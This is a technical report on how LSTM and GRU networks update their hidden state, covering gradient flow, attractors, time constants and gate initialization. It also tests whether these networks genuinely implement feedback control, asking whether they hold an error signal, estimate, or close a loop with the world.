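# How trained gated recurrent networks update their state, and whether they implement feedback control

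## What is a gated recurrent network, and what would count as feedback control in one?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A gated recurrent network adds learned multipliers, called gates, that set how much of the old state to keep and how much new content to add at each step. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM, the older of the two standard designs. The other, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), is more compact and dates from 2014.

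A gated recurrent network feeds its own state back into itself at every step, and a trained one can recover from disturbances, so it can look like a feedback controller. A thermostat is a feedback controller because it compares the temperature it measures with the temperature someone has set, and acts to reduce the difference. Whether a trained gated network does anything similar is an empirical question, but the claim needs to be defined before it can be tested.

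### The update, and how training shapes it

In its general form the update is

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state after step $t$ and $x_t$ is the input at that step. The function $F$ and its weights stay the same throughout the sequence. In the simplest ungated network, $F$ multiplies the old state by a weight matrix, adds a weighted copy of the input and a constant, and squashes each number with a function such as tanh. The network's output at step $t$ depends only on $h_t$, so whatever the network retains about the past has to sit in that vector.

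The usual way to train the weights is backpropagation through time. It unrolls the network into a chain of identical copies, one for each step, and measures the error in the outputs (the loss). It then applies the chain rule backwards along the chain to find how much each weight contributed to the loss. Each step backwards multiplies the signal by a Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the state at one step changes the state at the next. A signal from an error at step 100 goes through 99 of these multiplications to reach step 1.

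*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) shows that if the size of every Jacobian stays below some number $\eta$ smaller than 1, the signal across a gap of $n$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $\eta^n$. With $\eta = 0.9$ and a gap of 100 steps, less than 0.003% of the signal is left. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. Factors above 1 can produce the opposite problem, a gradient that explodes.

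The effect was severe in one of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's tasks, which required a network to remember the first symbol of a sequence and reproduce it at the end. Ungated networks trained with an exact-gradient method succeeded in up to 78% of trials when the gap was 4 steps, and in none when it was 10. Their LSTM succeeded in every trial with a gap of 100 steps.

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal. The network recomputes it at each step, usually from the current input and the previous hidden state. When the gate on old content stays near 1, the network can carry a value across many steps and keep the training signal from vanishing over those steps. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) accordingly describes gating as "a learned modulation of the recurrent Jacobian".

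### Fixed points, attractors and eigenvalues

The Jacobian matters as much when the network is running as when it is learning, and we can see why in a network whose state is a single number. Suppose the update is $h_t = a\,h_{t-1}$, with no input. Zero is a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. Suppose we then push the state from 0 to 1 and let the network run.

| $a$ | State after 10 steps | State after 50 steps |
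|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |

With $a = 0.9$ the disturbance shrinks toward zero, so zero is an attractor, meaning that nearby states return to it. The time constant, which is the number of steps a value takes to decay to about 37% of its size, is roughly nine and a half. With $a = 1.1$ zero is still a fixed point, but even the smallest disturbance grows and moves the state away from it. With $a = 1$ a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks, which is called marginal stability. Every value is then a fixed point, so the network holds any value it is given.

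A constant input $x$ shifts the state without changing this behavior. The state settles at $10x$ under $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x$, but it never settles under $h_t = h_{t-1} + x$ because it adds up its inputs.

In practice, a hidden state has hundreds of numbers, and the Jacobian takes the place of $a$. Its eigenvectors are the directions that it only stretches or shrinks, and each eigenvalue is the factor for its direction. Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case the state rotates as it grows or shrinks. Suppose a two-number state has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. A push along the first direction persists, while a push along the second halves at every step, so the state returns to a line and can rest anywhere on it. This line is called a line attractor, and it can store a graded quantity. A fixed point with some eigenvalues below 1 in size and some above is a saddle. States move toward it along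 most directions and away from it along a few.

This analysis is only approximate for a nonlinear network, since the Jacobian describes small disturbances near one point. The Hartman–Grobman theorem, which justifies the analysis, also excludes the marginal case, where an eigenvalue has size exactly 1. The network relies on that case to store information. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) acknowledges this gap and reports that it has not caused major trouble in practice.

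Stability and memory are in tension, because the same factor that shrinks a disturbance going forwards shrinks the training signal going backwards. Pascanu and colleagues point out that a vanishing gradient means the state at a late step no longer depends on the state at an early one, so the network is close to converging on an attractor. An attractor removes noise, but along the same directions it also removes information about what happened earlier.

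### Two meanings of "error"

In the first LSTM paper, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber call the central part of each memory cell the "constant error carrousel". "Error" here means training error, so the name does not show that the network implements feedback control.

Their argument starts with one unit connected to itself. Passing a training signal back one step through the unit multiplies the signal by the slope of the unit's activation function times the weight of the self-connection. For the signal to keep its size, that product must equal 1 at all times, so the activation function must be linear. The simplest choice is the identity function with a self-connection of weight 1.0, which lets a training signal circulate in the unit indefinitely without shrinking. They added gates because such a unit alone cannot store some inputs and ignore others through the same weight, or release its content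 at some times and withhold it at others.

After training, these signals are gone. The running cell holds a number and adds gated input to it, without using a target value. On its own, the constant error carousel therefore corrects no errors while the network runs, despite its name. It is the case $a = 1$ from the table, so if noise shifts the stored value by 0.2, it stays off by 0.2. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a version of this problem, in which a cell's internal state drifts away over time when its inputs are mostly positive or mostly negative. To counter it, they started training with the input gate biased towards closed.

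### What a feedback controller does

In control engineering, the error signal is a quantity in the running system. When a controller heats a room, the room is the plant, the thing the controller acts on. The reference $r$ is the desired temperature, $y$ is the measured temperature, and the error is $e = r - y$. The loop is closed when the controller's output affects its later measurements and the controller uses those measurements. A heater on a timer runs in an open loop, so it holds the right temperature only if the person who set the timer knew how the room loses heat and nobody opens a window.

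The commonest controller by far adds up three responses to the error. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, write it as

$$u = k_p e + k_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + k_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

where $u$ is the control signal, here the heat, and the three $k$'s are adjustable gains. The initials of the terms (proportional, integral, derivative) give PID control its name.

The proportional term reacts to the present error. If it acts alone, a room that leaks heat settles below the reference temperature, because the room needs some heating even at the right temperature, but zero error produces zero heat. In a simulated example by Åström and Murray, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave lasting errors of 50%, 33% and 17% of the requested change. Higher gains reduce the error but make the output oscillate more, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

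The integral term removes the offset. If the control signal and the error both settle to constant values, the error must be zero, because otherwise its accumulated sum would keep growing and the control signal could not have settled. This argument requires only that a steady state exists, so it holds even if the plant is nonlinear and we don't know how the room leaks. Integral control needs memory to accumulate past errors. That accumulator is a state with $a = 1$, which is one reason a recurrent network is a plausible place to look for integral action.

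The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, in effect projecting the current trend a short way into the future. It damps oscillation but amplifies measurement noise, and engineers often leave it out. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, in which 94.4% of the controllers used only the proportional and integral terms.

"Feedback controller" also has a looser meaning that would make the question trivial. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses "feedback controller" and "policy" as synonyms for any rule that maps the current state or measurement, and possibly a reference, to an action. By that definition, every recurrent network that steers a drone from its sensor readings is a feedback controller, whatever happens inside it. The definition suits the paper's purpose, but it leaves open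 whether the network contains anything that works as an error.

### Correcting an estimate

A second kind of error correction involves no action at all. Suppose the thermometer is noisy and the task is only to know the room's temperature. The Kalman filter, the optimal estimator for linear systems with Gaussian noise, first predicts the temperature from its previous estimate. It then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading:

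$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K \times (\text{reading} - \text{prediction})$$

In this one-dimensional case, the gain $K$ is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the prediction's and sensor's variances. With a prediction of 20 degrees (variance 1) and a reading of 22 (variance 3), the gain is a quarter and the new estimate is 20.5. A sensor with lower variance would raise the gain.

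The formula is also a weighted average, with weight $1-K$ on the prediction and $K$ on the reading. A gate combines old and new content in much the same way, but this similarity does not show that a network contains a prediction error, because any weighted average of an old value and a new one can be written as the old value plus a fraction of the difference. The network contains a prediction error only if the new content behaves like evidence about the same quantity that the old content estimates, and the weight depends on how reliable each one is.

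### Three claims that "control-like" can make

People who call a recurrent network control-like may mean that it returns its own state to a stable set after a disturbance, that it corrects an estimate with new evidence, or that it corrects the outside world through its actions. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

The claim about the network's own state is modest and has good support. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, trained an ungated network of 1,000 units to store three independent bits, each of which a brief pulse could set to +1 or −1. They found 26 fixed points in the trained network. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and most of the rest were saddles between them. After a small push, this network returns to its memory, but a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom. One can describe the marble's motion as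 a response to its distance from the bottom, but nothing in the marble computes that distance, and there is no reference that someone could reset without changing the rest of the system.

Estimation requires more, because the correction must depend on a comparison with incoming evidence. It can still happen entirely in an open loop. For example, a network that tracks a hidden temperature from recorded readings has no influence on the next reading. Controlling the outside world requires a closed loop, but it may require very little estimation. A mechanical thermostat regulates a room's temperature with no estimate beyond its current measurement.

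The word "feedback" makes these cases easy to confuse, because every recurrent network has feedback connections among its units. The textbook's companion site at Caltech defines feedback as two or more dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other. For the claim about the outside world, those systems are the network and the plant, so the connections inside the network don't show whether the claim is true.

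### Four tests

A trained network comes without a labelled error signal, so the case for feedback control has to rest on tests such as these:

1. The network represents an error, or something equivalent to one.
2. The response opposes that error.
3. Changing the represented error or reference changes the output in the predicted direction and by roughly the predicted amount.
4. Performance depends on the loop being closed.

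The words "or something equivalent" are needed because even textbook controllers do not always use $r - y$ in every term. In a common variant of PID control, only the integral term acts on the error, and the other two act on the measured output alone. A network might likewise hold the reference and the measurement in separate directions of its state and combine them only at the output. The second test checks the sign of the response, because a system can represent the error and still act to increase it, as a thermostat with crossed wires does when it heats a room that is already too hot.

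Researchers often approach the first test with a linear probe, a linear model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, a network could have two hidden numbers, where the first always equals the error and the output depends only on the second. A probe would read the error perfectly, but changing the first number would not affect the output. If the inputs include both the reference and the measurement, the error is already a linear function of the inputs, so a probe may well recover it even from an untrained network. In a closed loop, a proportional controller's action is a multiple of the error, so a probe that seems to have found the error may have found a copy of the action.

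The third test therefore needs a causal intervention, in which the experimenter changes an activation or weight, holds everything else fixed, and compares the output with a prediction made beforehand. If a network acts like a proportional controller with a gain of 2, raising the represented error by 0.1 should raise the output by about 0.2. An erratic output after a large change proves little, since almost any network can produce one when its state leaves the range it had in training. A null result is also ambiguous, because the rest of the network may use a different direction from the one a probe finds.

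Sussillo and Barak tested whether the saddles governed the switch from one memory to another by varying the size of an input pulse in small increments from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to a saddle, then crossed over to the new memory. Because they changed the input rather than a represented error, the experiment shows how the network moves between stable states but doesn't test for feedback control. They also found two fixed points with "no obvious utility", which suggests that a trained network can contain structures that don't help it perform the task.

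The fourth test distinguishes feedback control from a memorised sequence of actions, which could succeed if the plant behaves the same way every time. An experimenter can disturb the plant, or feed the network observations recorded in an earlier run while its actions drive the plant. The recorded observations should make a feedback controller perform worse, but not a network that follows a memorised sequence.

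The equivalent test for an estimator is to withhold new readings and see whether it keeps updating its estimate from prediction alone. In a network that only holds its own state steady, the feedback loop is the recurrent connection. Cutting that connection destroys the memory as well as the correction, so perturbing the state is a more informative test.

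## How do the gates change the state at each step?

To look for an error signal inside an LSTM or a GRU, we need to know which quantities its update combines, and in what order. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step. The cell state $c$ is its internal memory, and the hidden state $h$ is the version of that memory that the gates, the candidate and the output layer receive as input.

### One step of an LSTM

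This is the version that Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, use, in slightly simpler notation:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(b_f + U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(b_i + U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t) && \text{input gate}\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(b_c + U_c h_{t-1} + W_c x_t) && \text{candidate}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t && \text{cell state}\\
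o_t &= \sigma(b_o + U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t) && \text{output gate}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

Training sets the weight matrices $W$ and $U$ and the bias constants $b$, and they stay fixed afterward. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means that two vectors are multiplied entry by entry, so every cell has its own three gates.

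Suppose one cell in an LSTM holds 2.0. If the forget gate is 0.9, the cell keeps 1.8. If the candidate is 0.8 and the input gate is 0.5, the cell adds 0.4 and now holds 2.2. The tanh function squashes 2.2 to 0.976. The hidden state is then 0.88 if the output gate is 0.9, or 0.1 if the output gate is 0.1. The cell holds 2.2 either way, so an LSTM can store something now and use it later.

The gates and the candidate depend on $h_{t-1}$, but not directly on $c_{t-1}$. If a cell's output gate was shut at the previous step, the cell's content doesn't influence what the network writes to it now, unless another cell exposes a copy. The content can still decay, but the network can't compare it with anything. In 2000, Gers and Schmidhuber added "peephole" connections, which run from the cell to the gates. They argued that a cell needs to control its gates for the network to learn precise timing,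 according to *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015). Many versions, including the equations above, leave the peepholes out.

Substituting the cell update into itself repeatedly shows what a cell contains. Starting from zero, it is a weighted sum of all past candidates:

$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Big(i_j \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k\Big)\, \tilde c_j \quad \text{(for one cell)}$$

The input gate sets a candidate's weight when it arrives, and the forget gate reduces that weight at each later step. *Recurrent Additive Networks* (Lee, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2017) describes a network whose state is only a weighted sum of its inputs, with gates that set the weights and without the usual nonlinearities. It performed on par with LSTMs on language modeling benchmarks. A candidate that responds to the stored state was therefore unnecessary on those tasks, so an LSTM's good performance on them is not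 evidence that its candidate contains a comparison.

### From the 1997 cell to the GRU

The original LSTM had input and output gates but no forget gate. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) notes that the modern equations reduce to this version when $f_t = 1$ at every step. The cell then has a self-connection with a fixed weight of 1, called the constant error carousel.

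During training, the output gate and the slope of the output squashing function scale an error signal once when it arrives at the cell's output. The signal then travels back through the cell at constant size for as many steps as necessary, and is scaled again when it leaves through the input gate. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber then used it to change the incoming weights and discarded it. A signal that crosses 1,000 steps is therefore rescaled twice, whereas an ungated network would rescale it 1,000 times.

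In *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the cell on a task in which the network reads random numbers and must output the sum of the two marked ones. They deliberately added biases that made the stored values drift, and relied on the input gate's initial bias to counter the drift. On sequences of at least 1,000 steps, the trained networks got an average of one test sequence wrong out of 2,560.

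In their 1997 experiments, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reset the network's activations after every sequence. A continuous stream has no marked endings at which to reset them, and a cell that can only add never discards its old content. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) found that the standard LSTM failed on continual versions of benchmark problems, while an LSTM with forget gates solved them easily.

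The forget gate also lets the cell shrink disturbances. If $f$ stays at 0.9, a disturbance of 0.2 in the stored value shrinks to 0.07 after ten steps. But the gate shrinks the stored value itself by the same proportion, so it isn't correcting the disturbance.

Greff and colleagues later compared the standard LSTM with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 training runs. No variant was significantly better. The forget gate and the squashing of the cell's output were the most critical components.

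The GRU appeared in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014). It has no separate cell state and only two gates. In the notation of Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, with biases left out, the update is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}) && \text{update gate}\\
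r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1}) && \text{reset gate}\\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})) && \text{candidate}\\
h_t &= (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

A GRU's update gate combines the roles of an LSTM's forget and input gates by setting what share of the old state to replace with the candidate. The reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. When the reset gate is near 0, the unit computes its candidate as if the current input were the first in the sequence. Unlike an LSTM, a GRU has no output gate, so it can't store a value while hiding it from the rest of the network.

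Some papers define $z$ the other way round. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), for example, multiply the old state by $z$ and the candidate by $1-z$, so an update gate of 0.9 means the network keeps 90% of the old state. In this report, $z$ is always the share of the old state that the network replaces.

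Chung and colleagues compared ungated networks, LSTMs and GRUs with roughly equal numbers of parameters. Gates helped a lot on some tasks, but neither gated design was consistently better than the other. On raw speech cut into sequences of 8,000 samples, the test loss was 7.62 for the ungated network, 1.26 for the LSTM and 0.88 for the GRU. On sequences of 500 samples, the losses were 6.44, 2.70 and 3.59. On four music datasets, all three were close, and the ungated network was narrowly the best on one.

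### Why the additive update preserves gradients

An ungated network passes its whole state through a weight matrix and a squashing function at every step, and backpropagation goes back through both. An LSTM cell also has a direct path, because $c_t$ contains $f_t\,c_{t-1}$. Along that path, backpropagation multiplies the training signal only by the forget gate at each step. If $f = 0.99$ throughout, about 37% of the signal remains after 100 steps.

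Explanations of the LSTM often stop there, as though $f_t$ were the whole derivative. However, the old cell state also affects $h_{t-1}$, which affects the gates and the candidate at the next step. For a network with a single cell, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dc_t}{dc_{t-1}} = f_t + o_{t-1}(1-\tanh^2 c_{t-1})\Big[c_{t-1}f_t(1-f_t)\,u_f + \tilde c_t\, i_t(1-i_t)\,u_i + i_t(1-\tilde c_t^{\,2})\,u_c\Big]$$

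where $u_f$, $u_i$ and $u_c$ are the weights from the hidden state to the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate. The three terms in the bracket describe how the old content changes what the network keeps, how much it adds, and what it adds.

These extra terms can be large. Suppose $f_t = 0.9$, $i_t = 0.5$ and $o_{t-1} = 0.8$, the old cell state and the candidate are both 0.5, and $u_f = u_i = 1$. If $u_c = 2$, the full derivative is 1.48, so a small disturbance grows even though the forget gate alone would shrink it. If $u_c = -2$, the derivative is 0.54, so a disturbance shrinks much faster than it would under the forget gate alone. Here, a cell value that is too high lowers the candidate, which in turn lowers the next cell value. An LSTM could therefore oppose disturbances to its own state through its recurrent weights, and someone who looked only at its forget gates would miss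 this. When the output gate is shut ($o_{t-1} = 0$), the extra terms vanish and the derivative is exactly $f_t$.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's training method discarded the extra terms, so the signal inside their cells was constant but was not the exact gradient of the loss. Graves and Schmidhuber switched to the full gradient in 2005, which restored those terms. Greff and colleagues list them in their backpropagation formulas, alongside the path that only the forget gate scales. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) describes the benefit more carefully than most papers, because it claims only that gated units have some computation paths on which the product of derivatives is close to 1, which allows for other paths on which it is not.

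### How long a cell remembers

If the forget gate stays at a constant value $f$ and the network adds nothing, a stored value shrinks to $f^n$ of its size after $n$ steps. Setting $f^n = 1/e$ and taking logarithms gives the time constant:

$$n = -\frac{1}{\ln f}$$

When $f$ is close to 1, this is approximately $1/(1-f)$.

| Forget gate $f$ | Input to the sigmoid | Time constant (steps) | Left after 100 steps |
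|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.4 | practically nothing |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 99.5 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 999.5 | 90% |

A gate of 0.99 holds a value ten times as long as a gate of 0.9, though the two look much the same on a plot of activations. The difference is clear on the scale of the sigmoid's input, where each tenfold increase in memory requires an increase of roughly 2.3.

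In a trained network the forget gate changes from step to step, so the share of the cell's earlier value that survives is the product of the gate's values at each step. Ninety-nine steps at 0.99 followed by one at 0.1 leave less than 4%, so the average gate value can be a poor guide to what a cell remembers. This product leaves out the extra terms in the derivative, so it describes the cell's direct path but not necessarily the whole network.

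### The GRU update as proportional correction

We can rearrange the GRU's last equation, for one unit, as

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + z_t\,(\tilde h_t - h_{t-1})$$

Suppose the candidate stays at 1, the state starts at 0 and $z = 0.2$. The state moves to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49. The gap between the state and the candidate shrinks by a fifth at each step, and after ten steps it is 0.11. This has the form of proportional correction, with the candidate as the reference and the update gate as the gain. Unlike the offset in a leaky room under proportional control, the gap approaches zero, because a GRU unit at its candidate value stays there without further correction.

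The resemblance depends on the candidate staying fixed. In a GRU, the network computes the candidate from its own state and the current input, so the candidate need not be a reference or a measurement of anything. Consider a unit with no input, $z = 0.2$ and a candidate of $\tanh(2h_{t-1})$. From a state of 0.1, the candidate is 0.197, which leaves a gap of 0.097. The unit moves a fifth of the way, to 0.119, but the candidate is now 0.235 and the gap has grown to 0.115. The state keeps rising and settles near 0.96. If it had started at −0.1, it would have settled near −0.96, so the unit acts as a switch that remembers the sign of its starting state. It follows the "correction" formula exactly at every step, but nobody has set a target value, and at first each correction widens the gap.

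An ungated network also fits the formula. Its update is $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, which we can write as $h_{t-1} + 1 \times (F - h_{t-1})$. We can write any update this way, so finding this form in a GRU's equations is not evidence of feedback control.

Determining what the candidate represents therefore requires studying trained networks. Some newer models have update rules that explicitly compare a desired value with a recalled one, but the GRU's update rule does not.

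An LSTM cell, unlike a GRU unit, has separate forget and input gates, so its state can grow larger than its candidate. If the gates and candidate stay constant, the cell settles at $i\tilde c/(1-f)$. With $f = 0.9$, $i = 0.5$ and $\tilde c = 0.8$, that is 4.0, five times the candidate. With $f = 1$, the cell adds the same amount at every step, so it can accumulate, as integral action requires. A GRU unit that starts at 0 can't accumulate for long, because its state is always an average of values between −1 and 1 and so stays in that range.

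### Gates as an estimate of how fast time passes

Tallec and Ollivier reached nearly the same equation from a different starting point, by asking what a recurrent network would need to cope with changes in the speed of its input. Ordinary networks handle such changes badly, and inserting a small fixed number of blanks between the elements of a sequence can make a task impossible for them to learn.

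The derivation starts from continuous time, where an ordinary recurrent network corresponds to

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \tanh(W x + U h + b) - h$$

Advancing this equation by one full time step gives back the usual ungated update. Now suppose the same input arrives at a constant fraction $\alpha$ of its original speed. For example, $\alpha = 0.1$ if a new character arrives only every ten steps. To behave as before, the network's state has to change at a fraction $\alpha$ of its original speed too, so the whole right-hand side gets multiplied by $\alpha$. In discrete steps this becomes

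$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \alpha\,\big(\tanh(W x_t + U h_t + b) - h_t\big)$$

This is a leaky network, and $1/\alpha$ is roughly how many steps it takes to forget.

If the speed varies, the constant $\alpha$ becomes the rate at which the input's clock is running at that moment. This rate is not known in advance, so Tallec and Ollivier estimate it with a learned function $g_t$ of the inputs and the state. Time never runs backwards, so $g_t$ must be positive. It should also stay below about 1, because otherwise the data change too quickly for the network's steps to follow. A sigmoid satisfies both conditions. Giving each unit its own $g_t$ lets different units run at different speeds, and the result is a GRU without the reset gate. This is close to an LSTM cell whose input gate is $g_t$ and whose forget gate is $1-g_t$. The argument does not produce the output gate, the reset gate or independent forget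 and input gates.

Tallec and Ollivier tested the idea by training networks of 64 units to output the previous character of a random sequence. This task is trivial at normal speed, but they stretched the sequences by repeating characters. Leaky and gated networks both solved the task perfectly when every character was repeated the same number of times, but only gated networks did when the number of repeats varied at random. Plain ungated networks fell behind in both cases once the stretching was moderate.

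The robustness has limits. When networks trained on stretches of 1 to 50 were tested on longer ones, accuracy fell from 100% to around 75% at ten times the training range. The decline was steeper for gated networks than for plain ones, though the plain networks had never reached 80%. Speeding the input up is worse than slowing it down because, as *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the network never receives information about changes that occur between two of its steps.

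By the same theory, a cell that must remember for about $T$ steps needs a forget gate near $1 - 1/T$, which means a bias of about $\ln(T-1)$. Earlier LSTMs commonly started with a forget bias of 1 or 2, which gives a time constant of about 3 or 8 steps if the rest of the gate's input averages out to zero. Tallec and Ollivier instead drew a different $T$ for each cell, up to the longest gap they expected in the data, and set the input gate's bias to the negative of the forget gate's bias. With this "chrono initialization", LSTMs learned to add two marked numbers seven times faster on sequences of 750 steps. On predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, the compression rate improved only from 1.38 to 1.37, probably because short-range dependencies dominate there.

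If gates set the network's speed, changing them should adapt a trained network to data that arrive at a different speed. *Geometric Deep Learning* points out that for a constant change of speed, only the gates need to be rescaled, and the other parameters can stay the same. For data at half speed, a gate value of 0.2 would become 0.1. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) studies this adjustment in trained networks, whereas the earlier work concentrated on initialization.

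The derivation yields the update $h + g(\tilde h - h)$ without using a reference or an error. On this reading, a gate sets how quickly the state approaches the candidate but does not affect where the candidate lies. A gate that opens wide in a trained network may therefore mean only that the input has started to change quickly. An experimenter would need to vary the error and how fast the input changes separately to conclude that the network has detected a large error.

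### Gates as learning rates during training

Gates also affect how quickly the weights change during training. For example, the backpropagation formulas that Greff and colleagues give imply that the training signal reaching the candidate's weights from a given step is proportional to the input gate at that step. All else being equal, a step with an input gate of 0.01 has a hundredth of the influence on those weights that it would have with the gate fully open.

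Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, extends this to signals that cross many steps. Livi studied leaky networks and simple gated ones of Tallec and Ollivier's kind, not LSTMs or GRUs. For a network with one gate shared by all units, the Jacobian is

$$J = g\,D\,U + (1-g)\,I + (\tilde h - h)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial h}$$

where $D$ contains the slopes of the squashing function and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term goes through the recurrent weights and the second is the direct path. The third exists because the gate depends on the state, and its size depends on the gap between candidate and state. From this, Livi argues that training uses a different effective learning rate for each time lag, equal to the nominal rate times the product of the gates $g$ over the steps in between, plus corrections.

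In Livi's experiments, training signals did depend on the lag, as claimed, but in the gated networks they lasted much longer than the gate product predicts. Livi trained the networks with plain gradient descent on two tasks, measured how strongly the signals survived at each lag, and fitted the exponent to which the gate product must be raised to match the measured decay. An exponent of 1 would mean that the gate product predicted the decay correctly, and a lower exponent means that signals lasted longer than predicted. On the adding task, the exponent was about 2.15 for leaky networks, between 0.30 and 0.43 for networks with a single gate, and between 0.55 and 0.58 for networks with one gate per unit. On the other task, sinmix, it fell during training to 0.42 for leaky networks and 0.18 for both gated kinds.

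The reason is probably the direct path, which is a correction term in Livi's formula but the main effect when a gate is nearly closed. With $g = 0.01$, the gate product over 100 steps is $10^{-200}$, while the direct path alone preserves $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of the signal.

Livi also found that gates concentrate the weight updates into fewer directions. Livi measured this with the ratio of the largest to the tenth-largest singular value of the gradients, which is high when a few directions dominate. On a task that presents the pixels of handwritten digits in scrambled order, the ratio was about 2,000 for gated networks and 22 for an ungated one. On the adding task, it was 30 to 33 for the gated networks and 24 for the ungated one. Some of the difference may come from the optimizer, because Livi trained the gated networks with plain gradient descent and the ungated one with Adam, which adapts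 the step size for each weight.

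## What kinds of memory and stability does gating make possible?

To store a graded quantity, such as an angle or a running total, a network needs a marginally stable direction in its state. The constant error carousel has one by design. In an ungated network, the trained weights have to produce that direction, and almost any change to them destroys it.

### Why an ungated network needs finely tuned weights

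Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two ungated units that inhibit each other. With a weight $w$ on the inhibition, the units follow

$$\frac{dh_1}{dt} = -h_1 + [1 - w h_2]_+, \qquad \frac{dh_2}{dt} = -h_2 + [1 - w h_1]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with 0. When $w = 1$ and both units are active, the sum $h_1 + h_2$ moves toward 1 while the difference $h_1 - h_2$ never changes. Every point on the line $h_1 + h_2 = 1$ is then a fixed point, so $h_1$ can store any number between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues are −2 across the line and 0 along it. In continuous time an eigenvalue is a rate of change and not a factor per step, so the marginal value is 0 instead of 1.

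For other weights, the difference changes at a rate of $w - 1$ times its own size, so a 1% error in the weights eventually destroys the graded memory. With $w = 0.99$, the difference shrinks with a time constant of 100 until both units hold the same value and the stored number is lost. With $w = 1.01$, it grows until one unit silences the other, and the pair stores only which unit started higher.

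Training itself causes such errors. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) points out that a network initialized with a continuous attractor (a line attractor or an equivalent shape, such as a ring) loses it as soon as gradient descent changes the weights.

Over short periods the damage is small. If states return to the attractor much faster than they drift along it, a slight change in the weights leaves a nearby surface of the same shape. This surface still attracts states, and they move slowly along it. Ságodi and colleagues show that the average memory error after a time $t$ is at most $t$ times the fastest drift speed on that surface. In the example with $w = 0.99$, a difference of 0.5 falls only to 0.45 after 10 time units.

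Gates make the tuning less delicate because the sigmoid flattens out near 1. If the input to an LSTM's forget gate drops from 7 to 6.5, the time constant of the cell's direct path falls from about 1,100 steps to about 670, which is still long. The gate also can't exceed 1, so the direct path never amplifies the cell's state, but the recurrent weights may, depending on the network as a whole.

### Slow modes in large random networks

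Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, analyzed large gated networks with random weights. Without external input, each unit follows

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = \sigma(\alpha z_i)\,(R_i - h_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is a weighted sum of the other units' outputs, $\tanh(g h_j)$. A separate set of random weights determines $z_i$, the input to the update gate. An output gate also scales what each unit sends to the others. This gate stays at one half in the results below, except where noted.

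The gain $\alpha$ sets how switch-like the update gate is. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 30 moves the gate from 0.55 to 0.998 when $z_i = 0.2$, and from 0.45 to 0.002 when $z_i = -0.2$. When a unit's gate is nearly closed, its state hardly changes, whatever its input, and this adds an eigenvalue close to 0, known as a slow mode. The number of slow modes grows as $\alpha$ rises. In the limit of infinite $\alpha$, the share of units with eigenvalues of exactly 0 equals the share of closed gates, which is about half when the gates have no biases.

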